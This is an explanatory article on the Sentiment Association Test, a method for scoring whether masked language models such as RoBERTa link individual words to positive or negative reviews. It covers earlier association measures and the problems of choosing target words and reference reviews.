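# The Sentiment Association Test: scoring a word by how strongly a language model links it to positive and negative reviews

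## What the Sentiment Association Test measures

The Sentiment Association Test measures whether a language model associates a particular word with praise, criticism or neither. A language model is a program that computes how probable each word is at a given place in a text. Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) proposed the test in *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*. Earlier work on sentiment in language models had mostly examined whole texts. Researchers varied a detail of the prompt, such as a sensitive attribute or the dialect, and rated the tone of what the model then wrote. Garg and colleagues argued that individual words can have a positive or negative bias of their own, and that even a subtle bias matters in uses such as market analysis and chatbots.

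### One run of the test

To score a word such as "cheese", the researcher starts with a review labelled positive, such as a viewer's praise of a film, and adds a short fixed sentence, the template: "It was [MASK]." Here, [MASK] stands for a missing word. The model processes the review and template together and returns the probability that each entry in its vocabulary fills the blank. The researcher records the probability for "cheese". It will be very small, since hardly anyone ends a film review with "It was cheese", but the test relies on how it changes from review to review.

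The test repeats these steps to get a probability for each of 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews. Garg and colleagues count the word as leaning toward the group with the higher average probability if the gap between the averages is large enough relative to the scatter within a group. On RoBERTa, the model family they mainly studied, "cheese" leaned negative.

Each pass through the model gives the probabilities of all words at once, so 4,000 passes are enough for any number of target words (the words being tested). Garg and colleagues used 1,200 target words, 400 each of positive, negative and neutral.

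Those three labels name a word's polarity. They come from a sentiment lexicon, a list of words that people have labelled or rated by polarity, and the researcher compares the model's polarity for each word with the human label. The 4,000 reviews, called the reference reviews, provide the positive and negative poles. The test relies on the assumption that a word has a positive polarity in the model if it is consistently more probable after a varied collection of positive reviews than after a varied collection of negative ones.

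### Where the probabilities come from

RoBERTa is a masked language model, which means it was trained to fill in blanks. The method comes from *BERT*, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who based it on the cloze task, a fill-in-the-gap exercise that Taylor described in 1953. Their training program picked 15% of the positions in a text at random, replaced the word at most of these with a blank marker, and then adjusted the model to make the missing word more probable. Repeating this over billions of words produces a model that can suggest words for a blank in a text it has never processed.

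The model's last step turns scores into probabilities. For the blank it computes one number, z, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose a vocabulary held only "great", "terrible" and "cheese", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a more positive review raised only the score of "great", to 4, the probability of "cheese" would fall to 0.02. A word's probability therefore depends on the other words' scores as well as its own, so a small change in it may come from those other scores.

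Real vocabularies are much larger. BERT's has about 30,000 entries and RoBERTa's about 50,000 (Liu, Ott and colleagues, *RoBERTa*, 2019). Many entries are fragments of words. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "scrolling" into "scroll" and "##ing" (*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, 2020), so a single blank has no probability for the whole word. In its simple form, the test works only for words that have their own entry.

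A masked language model fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. The models behind most chat systems work from left to right and, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), can use only past words. This difference matters less in this test because the blank comes at the end, followed only by a full stop.

Researchers still use and develop masked models. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes these models as progressing more slowly since RoBERTa than left-to-right models, with a recent revival that borrows components and far larger training sets from the latter. *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT among the newer masked models. Some of the training has also changed, and the experiments in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) favour left-to-right training followed by blank-filling over blank-filling alone. Researchers can still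 run the test on any masked model that predicts words for a blank.

### What "bias" means here

Garg and colleagues say a model has a sentiment bias on a word if it links the word more strongly to positive or to negative reviews while the lexicon labels the word neutral. A bias in this narrow sense need not harm anyone. For example, a bias against "cheese" harms no social group, and whether it causes any other harm depends on how people use the model.

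In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) use "bias" for any prior information in a learning system, some of which intelligence requires, and "prejudice" for bias that is harmful. They argue that no algorithm can tell the two apart by itself, since the distinction depends on knowledge of a society and its history. Their example is a crude program that gives every word a positive or negative value based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text, then rates a film review by adding up the values. In the word representations they examined, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, so the program would rate a review higher or lower depending on the names of the actors and characters in it.

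The same method can test for prejudice if the target words are names or terms for groups. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) describes a closely related score by Kurita and colleagues (2019). The score starts from the probability of a word such as "orchid" at the start of a sentence that ends in "is filthy". To adjust for how common the word is, it divides this probability by the probability of "orchid" when "filthy" is also blanked out. The same calculation for "termite" gives the comparison. With first names or group terms in place of "orchid" and "termite", the score measures social bias.

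The narrow definition treats the lexicon as the standard of correctness. This is a weakness because when the model and the lexicon disagree about a word, either can be wrong.

### Counting neighbours

Twenty years before Garg and colleagues, Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, inferred the polarity of words, which they called semantic orientation, without a neural network. They hypothesised that a word tends to have the same polarity as its neighbours. They chose seven words of praise (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and seven of criticism (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior), and measured how strongly any other word associates with each group.

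As one measure of association they took pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w \,\&\, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that the two words occur together, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other. Unrelated words score zero, words that attract each other score above it, and words that avoid each other score below. A word's orientation is then the sum over the praise words minus the sum over the criticism words:

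$$\mathrm{SO}(w) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{praise}} \mathrm{PMI}(w, c) \;-\; \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{criticism}} \mathrm{PMI}(w, c)$$

Because there are seven words on each side, p(w) cancels out, so a common word gains no advantage over a rare one. Turney and Littman estimated the probabilities by querying AltaVista, a search engine that could restrict results to pages on which two words appeared within ten words of each other. It indexed roughly 350 million English pages, containing at least a hundred billion words. The experiment took 50,344 queries and about 70 hours.

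Turney and Littman checked the scores against 3,596 words from the General Inquirer, an older lexicon that labels 1,614 of them positive and 1,982 negative. The sign of the score matched the label for 82.8% of the words, compared with 55% if every word were called negative. Accuracy rose to 95.5% when they kept only the half of the words with the most extreme scores, so accuracy on the milder half works out to about 70%. Based on their result for the top three quarters, accuracy on the mildest quarter works out to about 59%, which is close to guessing.

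That pattern matters for the Sentiment Association Test, which focuses on the mild end of the scale. Turney and Littman had no neutral words in their test set, so their accuracy measures how well association separates praise from criticism, but not how well it recognises neutral words. People also find it harder to judge whether a word is neutral than to tell praise from criticism. Turney and Littman cite an earlier study in which four people checked adjectives that the study's two researchers had labelled positive or negative. The four accepted that 89% of the adjectives had a polarity, and they gave those adjectives the researchers' label 97% of the time.

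Turney and Littman replaced the fourteen reference words that form their poles with others of the same label and similar frequency, and the method did much worse. The substitutes included "pick", "raise" and "capital", which are negative only in phrases such as "capital offense". Twenty-five raters confirmed that the new words depended more on context. The sentiment of target words can also depend on context. "Unpredictable" is a complaint about a car's steering but can be a compliment to a film's plot. A method that gives each word one score for all its uses cannot represent this difference.

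### From reaction times to word vectors

The Sentiment Association Test takes its name and design from a second line of work, which began in psychology. In 1998 Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share one key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and the psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of how closely the concepts are linked in memory. Researchers still dispute how well the test measures unconscious attitudes.

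Caliskan-Islam and colleagues carried the design over to word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers (300 in their case) that a program derives from the contexts in which the word occurs, so that words with similar contexts receive similar vectors. In place of reaction time they used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is larger the more nearly the vectors point the same way. Their Word Embedding Association Test compares a word w with a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones:

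$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{mean}} \cos(w, a) \;-\; \underset{b \in B}{\mathrm{mean}} \cos(w, b)$$

For two sets of target words, X (flowers, say) and Y (insects), the test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum over Y. To find out whether chance could have produced it, the researchers divide the same words into two equal groups in other ways and count how often the statistic comes out larger. The effect size expresses the gap in standard deviations:

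$$d = \frac{\underset{x \in X}{\mathrm{mean}}\; s(x, A, B) \;-\; \underset{y \in Y}{\mathrm{mean}}\; s(y, A, B)}{\underset{w \in X \cup Y}{\mathrm{std}}\; s(w, A, B)}$$

The effect size cannot exceed 2. For 25 flowers and 25 insects, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues obtained 1.50 with embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, while the 32 people in the original psychological experiment had produced 1.35. The researchers warn that the human and machine figures are not comparable, because the deviations are between people in one case and between words in the other. For European American against African American first names, the embeddings gave 1.41. The journal version of the work, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, appeared in *Science* in 2017.

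Garg and colleagues name this test as their inspiration, but the closest precursor to their own test is a variant in the same work that scores one word at a time. The variant divides s by the standard deviation of w's similarities to all the words in A and B together. This gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the same form of comparison that Garg and colleagues use. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried the variant on the names of 50 occupations, with male and female terms as the two poles. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, which is good evidence that a single word's score can track something real.

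An embedding of this kind gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Models such as BERT compute a new representation for each context, so the test needed sentences. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put the words into templates with minimal content, such as "This is …" or "… is here", and compared the vectors of whole sentences. The results were inconsistent. With BERT, the test comparing flowers and insects gave a non-significant effect size of 0.22 for bare words and a significant one of 0.62 for sentences. Two tests that should agree, one pairing gender with mathematics and art and the other with science and art, gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14 for the same model.

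May and colleagues suspected that their templates carried more meaning than they had hoped, or that the cosine is a poor measure of similarity for such models. They also cautioned that the method can detect a bias but cannot show that there is none. This also applies to the Sentiment Association Test, where a word that shows no gap between positive and negative reviews may still show one with a different template or different reviews.

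Part of the unevenness came from a programming error that Husse and Spitz found in May and colleagues' code. For one model, ELMo, the program had passed in each sentence as a string of characters instead of a list of words. Correcting the error raised the score for flowers and insects from 0.42 to 1.18, and the score for male and female names with career and family from −0.38 to 1.38.

### Reading probabilities in context

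Garg and colleagues kept the positive and negative poles but changed what represents them and how to measure a word's distance from them. The Sentiment Association Test uses 4,000 reviews, where Turney and Littman used fourteen words and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used fifty. This partly addresses the concern that a reference word's sentiment can change with context, since a review supplies its own context. The test measures the probability that the model assigns to a word, which training directly shaped, instead of an angle between vectors, whose relevance to a model's behaviour is open to doubt.

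The test measures what a language model predicts for a blank that comes after a review. It doesn't count words that occur together, so "cheese" need not appear in any of the 4,000 reviews. Turney and Littman's method always gives the same score for a word when applied to the same collection of pages, but the Sentiment Association Test can give different scores when two models are tested with the same reviews, and that difference is a finding about the models. Text statistics affect the score only through the model's training. RoBERTa learned from over 160 gigabytes of books, encyclopedia articles, news, web pages and stories, so its scores reflect the patterns of praise and complaint in those texts.

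The test is still mathematically close to the older method. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the factor by which one word's presence changes another's probability. Subtracting its value for a negative context from its value for a positive one cancels the word's overall frequency and leaves the logarithm of the ratio between the word's probabilities in the positive and negative contexts. A researcher can compute this ratio from the model's output, using reviews as the contexts, but Garg and colleagues compare plain averages instead.

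Scores based on probabilities can still vary widely with the choice of words. Husse and Spitz recomputed Kurita and colleagues' score on BERT for flowers and insects. It was 0.41 with only the general words ("flower", "insect" and their plurals) as targets, and 0.09 with the full lists of 25 flowers and 25 insects. Rare words were the main difficulty, because their probabilities in a blank are tiny. When Husse and Spitz used sentences from Reddit instead of templates, some probabilities became too small for the computer to handle. Across their experiments, the measures that use cosines were more stable, but they tested only one probability measure. Garg and colleagues' test also has to work with very small probabilities, because many neutral target words are nouns like "cheese" that rarely follow "It was", and its results depend heavily on which words the researcher chooses.

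## Choosing the words to test

Garg and colleagues scored three lists of 400 words, one positive, one negative and one neutral. The positive and negative lists serve as a check on the method, since a working test should find words of praise more probable after favourable reviews. The test is meant to find bias in the neutral words, so the count of biased words is only as reliable as the neutral labels.

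### Strong words from VADER

The positive and negative words come from VADER, a sentiment lexicon for social media. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) gathered over 9,000 candidates from older lexicons and from lists of emoticons, acronyms and slang. Ten people rated each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with 0 for neutral or not applicable. Hutto and Gilbert kept the just over 7,500 candidates whose mean rating was not zero and whose ratings had a standard deviation, a measure of how much the raters disagreed, below 2.5. "Great" has a mean rating of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

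The raters were online workers who had passed a reading test and a training session. Hutto and Gilbert asked them for the score that "most other people" would choose, because pilot tests had shown that this wording reduced the spread of the ratings without significantly changing the means. The means are good estimates of common opinion, but the standard deviations probably understate how much individual reactions to a word vary.

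To check that RoBERTa responds to sentiment, Garg and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the 400 positive words after each review and subtracted the average for the 400 negative words. They report a mean difference of 0.0082 after positive reviews and −0.00019 after negative ones. The signs are as expected, but 0.0082 is too large to be possible if each word has its own entry in the vocabulary. The probabilities for one blank add up to 1, so the average over 400 entries cannot exceed 1/400, or 0.0025. The figure may be a misprint, or the program may have counted some entries more than once. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), the differences were 0.0011 and −0.00079, which are possible and have the same signs.

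Even if the test scores these words correctly, that would show only that it detects strong polarity. Neutral targets are at the mild end of the scale, where Turney and Littman's method did little better than guessing. Words such as "okay" would be a harder and more useful check.

### Where the neutral words came from

VADER has no words with a mean of zero, so Garg and colleagues needed another source for the neutral list. They cite the version of the MPQA opinion corpus that Deng and Wiebe presented in *MPQA 3.0* (2015). It contains 70 news documents in which annotators marked phrases that express an attitude, along with who holds the attitude and what its target is. Garg and colleagues do not explain how they got single neutral words from this corpus.

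MPQA's *Subjectivity Lexicon* is a word list, available as a separate download from the corpus. Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann (2009), in *Recognizing Contextual Polarity*, describe a lexicon of this kind with over 8,000 "subjectivity clues", single words that can express a belief, an emotion or another state of mind. They labelled a clue neutral if it evokes nothing positive or negative out of context. They gave this label to only 6.9% of the clues (about 550 words), including "feel", "think" and "entirely".

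"Entirely" is also one of Garg and colleagues' targets, and "speculation" and "notion" would fit the lexicon too. But a list of opinion words probably wouldn't include "carrots", "tires" or "December", so at least part of the neutral list may come from the text of the news documents.

If it does, the label has a different meaning, because in the corpus "neutral" describes a phrase as it is used in its sentence. Wilson and colleagues give the example "Gavin Elementary School was condemned in April 2004", where "condemned", which usually expresses criticism, expresses none. They also compared each clue's label out of context with its use in a sample of the news text. Of 2,284 neutral uses, 1,486 (65%) were of words that the lexicon labels positive, negative or both. A neutral phrase is therefore poor evidence that the words in it are neutral. A news report can call a disease deadly as a plain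 fact, which may be how "deadly" got onto the neutral list.

### Wrong label, shared association or model bias

RoBERTa-large, the larger of the study's two RoBERTa models, linked "deadly", "overweight", "screaming" and "vodka" more strongly to negative reviews than to positive ones. Garg and colleagues counted all four words as biased, but a link like this has three possible explanations.

When the model's score disagrees with a word's label, the label may be wrong and the score may be right. "Deadly" is on the neutral list, but most people would call it negative. The list also includes "plight", "adversity" and "precious". Established lexicons contain such mistakes too. Wilson and colleagues changed the polarity of about 80 words from older lists, including "apocalypse", which the General Inquirer labels positive.

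People may share the model's association even when a word's meaning is neutral. "Overweight" describes a person's weight, but many people hear a judgement in it. "Vodka" makes some people think of parties and others of alcoholism. A model can learn these associations from what people write, in which case its lean reflects the writers as well as the model. A lean against "overweight" could still harm people described that way, but a lean against "vodka" probably wouldn't harm anyone.

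The lean may also exist only in the model. RoBERTa-base, the smaller model, linked "carrots" more strongly to negative reviews, though most people have little reason to associate the word with a bad review. Such a lean is the clearest evidence of a fault in the model, but it is the hardest to establish because the researcher has to show that people do not share it.

### How far people agree

People tell praise from criticism more reliably than they recognise neutral words. In Wilson and colleagues' study, two annotators labelled 447 phrases from the news corpus and agreed on 82% of them, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72.

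Most of the disagreements were about whether a phrase was neutral. Of the 81 phrases the annotators labeled differently, 68 were labeled neutral by one annotator, and only seven were labeled positive by one and negative by the other. The annotators could mark a label as uncertain, and at least one of them did so for 18% of the phrases. Excluding those phrases raised agreement to 90%. These figures are for phrases in context, so they may not apply exactly to single words, but they show that the neutral label needs the most checking.

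### Using graded ratings

Graded ratings give more information than a label, because the mean shows how far a word is from neutral and the standard deviation shows whether people agree. A quick first check is to look up every neutral target in VADER's lexicon file, which gives the mean, the standard deviation and the raw ratings for each entry (described on VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* page). A clearly positive or negative mean contradicts a neutral label. A word's absence from the file is weak evidence that it is neutral, because Hutto and Gilbert chose candidates that people use to express sentiment and may never have had "vodka" rated.

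Psychologists have rated many more ordinary words for valence (how positive or negative a word is). Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert published a widely used set in 2013. It covers 13,915 words and draws on 1,827 US raters, according to *Machine individuality* (2026). The instructions, reprinted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), asked people to rate, from 1 to 9, how they felt while reading each word, and to choose 5 if they felt "completely neutral, neither happy nor sad". In the published scores, high numbers are positive. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) gives 8.5 for "happiness" and "vacation" and 1.3 for "rapist".

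The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon is larger, with 19,971 terms scored from 0 to 1. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) explains that raters saw four words at a time and picked the two that fitted a quality best and worst, instead of rating each word on a scale. Each answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the two middle words. Raters could not call a word neutral, which is a drawback for this test. A score of 0.5 puts a word in the middle of the list, but people may not feel neutral about that word. The Glasgow Norms are smaller, with 4,668 words in the version that *Machine individuality* used, but have about 33 ratings per word.

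With such ratings, a researcher can check whether people share the model's associations. Suppose the model leans negative on a word that the lexicon labels neutral. On the nine-point scale, a mean of 2 would indicate that the label is wrong, and a mean of 4 would suggest that people share a mild negative association. If the mean is 5, the researcher also needs the standard deviation. Ratings spread across the scale would show that people disagree about the word and that the model's lean matches some of their views. If nearly everyone chose 4, 5 or 6, the negative association is probably specific to the model.

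Ratings are an imperfect standard. Warriner and colleagues asked about feelings, while the Sentiment Association Test is about praise and criticism. "Funeral" may sadden a reader without criticising anything. A single rating also depends on which meaning the raters had in mind. Most people probably think of "turkey" as a bird or a meal, but in a film review a turkey is a flop, so a negative score may reflect the model's correct knowledge of slang.

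A researcher can ask a chat model to rate a word that has no human rating. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* did this for phrases. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's valence ratings of a set of images correlated at 0.89 with people's, and its ratings of words gave similar results. But the model's answers varied less than people's, so they would hide the disagreement that matters here. Using such ratings would also be circular, because one language model's rating cannot show that another model's lean is absent in people.

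### Words that can fill the blank

A word with a reliable human rating can still be unsuitable, because its score depends on how the model's vocabulary stores it and how well it fits the template.

For a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces, the usual remedy is to multiply the probabilities of the pieces, as Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, do in their tests for gender bias. For a word w with pieces t₁ to tₖ, the template needs k blanks, and the estimate is

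$$p(w) \approx p(t_1) \times p(t_2) \times \dots \times p(t_k)$$

The product treats the pieces as independent, which they are not. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "New York" and "Los Angeles". With two blanks, each of the four words has a probability of 0.5 in its place, so the product is 0.25 for "New York" instead of 0.5, and also 0.25 for "New Angeles". Filling the blanks one after another avoids this error, but it requires extra passes through the model for each split word after each of the 4,000 reviews.

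The product also shrinks with each additional piece, and a template with two blanks is a different prompt from a template with one, so scores for whole and split words are not directly comparable. Leaving out split words is simpler, but it skews the list towards common words and may exclude names or group terms needed to study prejudice.

Word fragments can also get onto a list by accident. Garg and colleagues report a negative lean for "ander", which is a piece of words such as "commander". Such mistakes are easy to make with RoBERTa because its vocabulary has separate entries for the same string with and without a space before it. The correct entry for "It was ___" is the one with the space. A program that looks up "cheese" without the space may score a word ending instead of the whole word.

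The targets included "PEOPLE", "Possible" and "Indeed", which RoBERTa stores separately from their lower-case forms. "Possible" with a capital usually begins a sentence or appears in a title, so it doesn't fit at the end of "It was ___". Words in full capitals can also signal emotion. When Hutto and Gilbert's raters judged pairs of otherwise identical tweets, capitalising a sentiment word raised the rated intensity by 0.73 points on average. A positive or negative score for "PEOPLE" may therefore come from the capitals rather than the word. Shrestha and colleagues avoided this problem by converting all their text to lower case.

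Grammar matters just as much. "It was obvious" is ordinary English, but "It was incorporate" is not, so the model gives "incorporate" a tiny probability after any review. Small changes in the scores of more likely words, or a detail of the review unrelated to sentiment, can change that probability by a large proportion, so most differences for such words are noise. "Shone" may be a partial exception, since it leaned positive in both RoBERTa models. Critics often write that an actor shone, and the models may have learned that link well enough to show it even in an ungrammatical sentence. The result is still weak evidence about how the models would treat "shone" in normal use.

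Shrestha and colleagues measure how natural a sentence is to a model by blanking out its words one at a time and checking how well the model predicts each. The resulting score, called pseudo-perplexity, is lower for more natural sentences. With BERT-large, "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8. They divide each sentence's weight in the analysis by this score. A researcher choosing target words could use the same measure to remove words that do not fit the template.

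They also treat the chosen words as a sample from a larger group. This matters for claims about a category, such as "the model leans against food", because a few unusual words can produce such a result. Their statistical model gives each word its own offset and then estimates how much of the remaining pattern the category explains. When they reanalysed an earlier study of 104 nouns this way, the nouns' association with men was still statistically significant, but gender explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

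### Building a word list

The following procedure deals with these problems before the test begins:

1. **Part of speech.** Choose words that complete "It was ___" naturally. Adjectives fit best. Nouns such as "cheese" and "speculation" are possible but belong in a separate group. Leave out plural nouns, and verb forms such as "incorporate".
2. **Single tokens.** Run each word through the model's own tokenizer, in lower case and with a space before it, and keep it if it comes back as one entry. If the study needs a word that splits, compare it only with words that have the same number of pieces.
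3. **Frequency matching.** Measure each word's prior probability, which is its probability in the blank when there is no review. Drop the words with the lowest values and group the rest with others of similar probability. This is better than matching by frequency in ordinary text, because a common word can still be rare after "It was".
4. **Control words.** Match each target with several words of the same part of speech and similar prior probability that people rate as neutral. If the controls move as much as the target does, the change says nothing about the target itself. Add mildly and strongly polar words to find out how small a lean the test can detect.
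5. **Human ratings.** Record a mean and a standard deviation for every word, controls included, and check which meaning the raters are likely to have had in mind. The NRC Emotion Lexicon can supply more neutral candidates: according to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), it marks about 14,000 terms as associated or not with positive and with negative sentiment, so a word with neither mark is a candidate. For words without a rating, VADER's documentation recommends ten independent raters. Collect these ratings before running the test, so that the model's scores cannot influence which words count as neutral.

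## Choosing the positive and negative reviews

The reference reviews are the test's only standard of praise and criticism. Anything else the reviews in one group share can also change a word's score, so the choice of reviews affects the results as much as the choice of target words.

### The four collections used in 2022

Garg and colleagues took their reviews from four public collections: film reviews from IMDB, product reviews from Amazon, reviews of restaurants and other businesses from Yelp, and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. They do not report how many reviews came from each collection, how long the reviews were, or how they turned star ratings into labels, so anyone who repeats the test has to make these choices again.

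In three of the collections, the label comes from the reviewer's rating. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, describe a common rule that counts four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative, and leaves out three-star reviews. On IMDB's ten-point scale, they treat 7 and above as positive and 4 and below as negative. A star rating gives the reviewer's overall verdict, so a four-star review can contain several complaints. For SST-2, people read each sentence and rated its sentiment, so the label applies to the exact words that the model processes.

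The collections also differ in the length of their texts. IMDB reviews are typically a couple of hundred words long, and SST-2 sentences about twenty. Amazon reviews tend to be in between. The 500 French ones sampled in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) averaged 56 tokens and ranged from 9 to 489. Aithal and Tan found that negative reviews were longer than positive ones in most of their collections, though not in IMDB, so a researcher should compare the lengths of the two groups before running the test.

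RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and some IMDB reviews are longer. Software usually shortens a text by cutting off its end, which would remove the template and its blank. Shortening the review before adding the template prevents this. Leaving out the longest reviews is safer still, since many reviewers put their verdict in the last lines, which shortening would remove.

Garg and colleagues argue that their reviews represent each polarity well because they cover films, food and products. Mixing subjects prevents the vocabulary of one subject from defining praise and criticism. But it also makes a word's probabilities vary more, because "cheese" is much more probable after a restaurant review than after a film review. If a word has a real association with positive or negative reviews in only one subject, that association can then be too small, relative to the variation, to count.

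### Polarity depends on the subject

Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, measured how much the polarity of words varies between 250 Reddit communities. They started with ten positive and ten negative words, linked words that appear in similar contexts, and scored every other word by how likely a random walk along the links was to reach it from each starting set. "Soft" was negative in a sports community and positive in one about women's perspectives. "Crazy" was negative in the women's community but not in the sports one.

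Communities that were hostile to each other could still use words in similar ways. The women's community often exchanged attacks with a men's community called TheRedPill, yet the rank correlation between their scores for strongly polar words was 0.58, compared with 0.41 between the women's community and the sports community, which had no quarrel. These are only two comparisons, but they suggest that a shared subject can matter more than shared opinions.

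Hamilton and colleagues applied the same method to 150 years of American English. More than 5% of the positive and negative words switched polarity completely. "Terrific", for example, was once strongly negative. Including moves into and out of neutral, more than 25% of all words changed label. This figure is less reliable because the method is poor at recognising neutral words. With historical text of the same kind, it scored 53 out of 100 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, when sorting present-day words into positive, neutral and negative.

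In product reviews, a word's sentiment also depends on the product. In *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020) looked for words whose usual label is wrong for a particular product. "Crush" is negative in the general lexicon they used, but crushing ice is good in a blender, and "cold" is praise for a fridge. When they corrected such labels, the accuracy of a simple program that adds up word scores rose from 61% to 79%. They measured this on 925 sentences, each containing at least one word that their method or a competing one had detected, so the gain on ordinary reviews would be smaller.

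If a word leans negative after film reviews, the result describes how the model treats the word in film reviews. Someone who wants to know how a model will handle feedback on kitchen equipment should use reviews of kitchen equipment. A general claim about the word should rest on the same lean appearing in several kinds of review.

Reviews can also carry social associations. Mishra, Mishra and Rathee (2019), in *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding*, trained word embeddings on 7.9 million Amazon reviews of DVDs and 3.4 million Yelp reviews of restaurants, then applied a version of the Word Embedding Association Test. In both collections, women's names were closer than men's to negative attributes such as "fickle" and "lazy", and men's names were closer to positive ones such as "loyal" and "sensible". The effect sizes were 1.69 for Amazon and 1.56 for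 Yelp. Although this does not show that negative reviews mention women more often, a researcher who uses names as target words should check how the reference reviews mention men and women before attributing a lean to the model.

### Mistaking a topic for a polarity

On RoBERTa-base, the neutral words that leaned negative included "cheese", "carrots", "turkey", "tires" and "dialog". These are all things a dissatisfied customer or viewer might write about, so one hypothesis is that the negative reviews discussed them more. A model assigns food words a higher probability after a text about food, whether or not the writer enjoyed the meal. If more of the negative reviews are about food, "cheese" will have a higher average probability after negative reviews even if the model links it with neither praise nor criticism. Garg and colleagues did not test for this possible topic confound, in which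 a difference in subject matter looks like a difference in polarity.

Suppose that a model gives "cheese" a probability of 0.0010 after every restaurant review and 0.0001 after every other review. If restaurants account for 20% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones, the averages are

$$0.2 \times 0.0010 + 0.8 \times 0.0001 = 0.00028$$

after positive reviews and

$$0.3 \times 0.0010 + 0.7 \times 0.0001 = 0.00037$$

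after negative ones. "Cheese" is about a third more probable after negative reviews, and the only reason is the larger share of restaurants.

This gap is only a quarter of the standard deviation among the positive reviews, and the lowest threshold Garg and colleagues used was half a standard deviation. "Cheese" and "carrots" passed a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. To produce a gap that large in this example, restaurants would have to account for 80% of the negative reviews and 20% of the positive ones. A topic that is rare in the positive reviews could produce it with a smaller difference in share, such as 16% of the negative reviews and 1% of the positive ones. An uneven mix of the four collections is therefore unlikely to explain the strongest leans, unless it was very uneven. A narrower topic, such as complaints about takeaway food, is a more plausible cause.

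*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) gives direct evidence that topic and polarity are linked in IMDB. In its simple classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, "romantic" counted towards a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" counted towards a negative one, although none of these words expresses a verdict. "Script" is also close in meaning to "dialog", which fits the hypothesis.

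Kaushik and colleagues also removed from their training reviews the passages that editors had changed to reverse the verdict. The remaining text could belong to a positive or a negative review, yet three kinds of classifier trained on it labelled 58% to 60% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, trained on the same text, did no better than guessing. Subject matter and style give only a little information about whether an IMDB review is positive or negative.

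Slang is a rival explanation for "turkey", and also for "cheese", which critics use for corny films. "Carrots" and "tires" have no such meaning.

Three checks can help separate these explanations. The easiest is to count how many positive and how many negative reviews contain each target word or a close relative, such as "pizza" for "cheese". If the word appears much more often in the negative reviews, the researcher can run the test again without the reviews that mention it. If the word's negative lean disappears, it was probably due to topic. Equal counts are weaker evidence that topic is not the cause, because a review can be about food without using any of the words on the researcher's list.

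Scoring each collection separately helps show why a word leans negative. If "cheese" leans negative only after film reviews, slang is the more likely cause. If it leans negative only after Yelp reviews, complaints about food may be the cause. If it leans only when the collections are combined, an uneven mix is probably responsible. Each collection needs enough reviews to be scored separately, and splitting the 2022 total evenly would give each one 500 positive and 500 negative reviews.

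The third check is to balance the topics. At a minimum, each collection should supply equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Amazon and Yelp also record which product or business a review is about, so a researcher can match a one-star review of a restaurant with a five-star review of the same restaurant. This removes differences between restaurants, but the two reviews may still discuss different things, such as the food in the positive review and the waiter in the negative one.

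### Positive words in negative reviews

Negative reviews tend to contain more positive words than negative ones. Aithal and Tan used VADER's word list to count both in reviews of films, restaurants, hotels, products and scientific papers. They found this pattern in every collection, although the difference in SST was not statistically significant.

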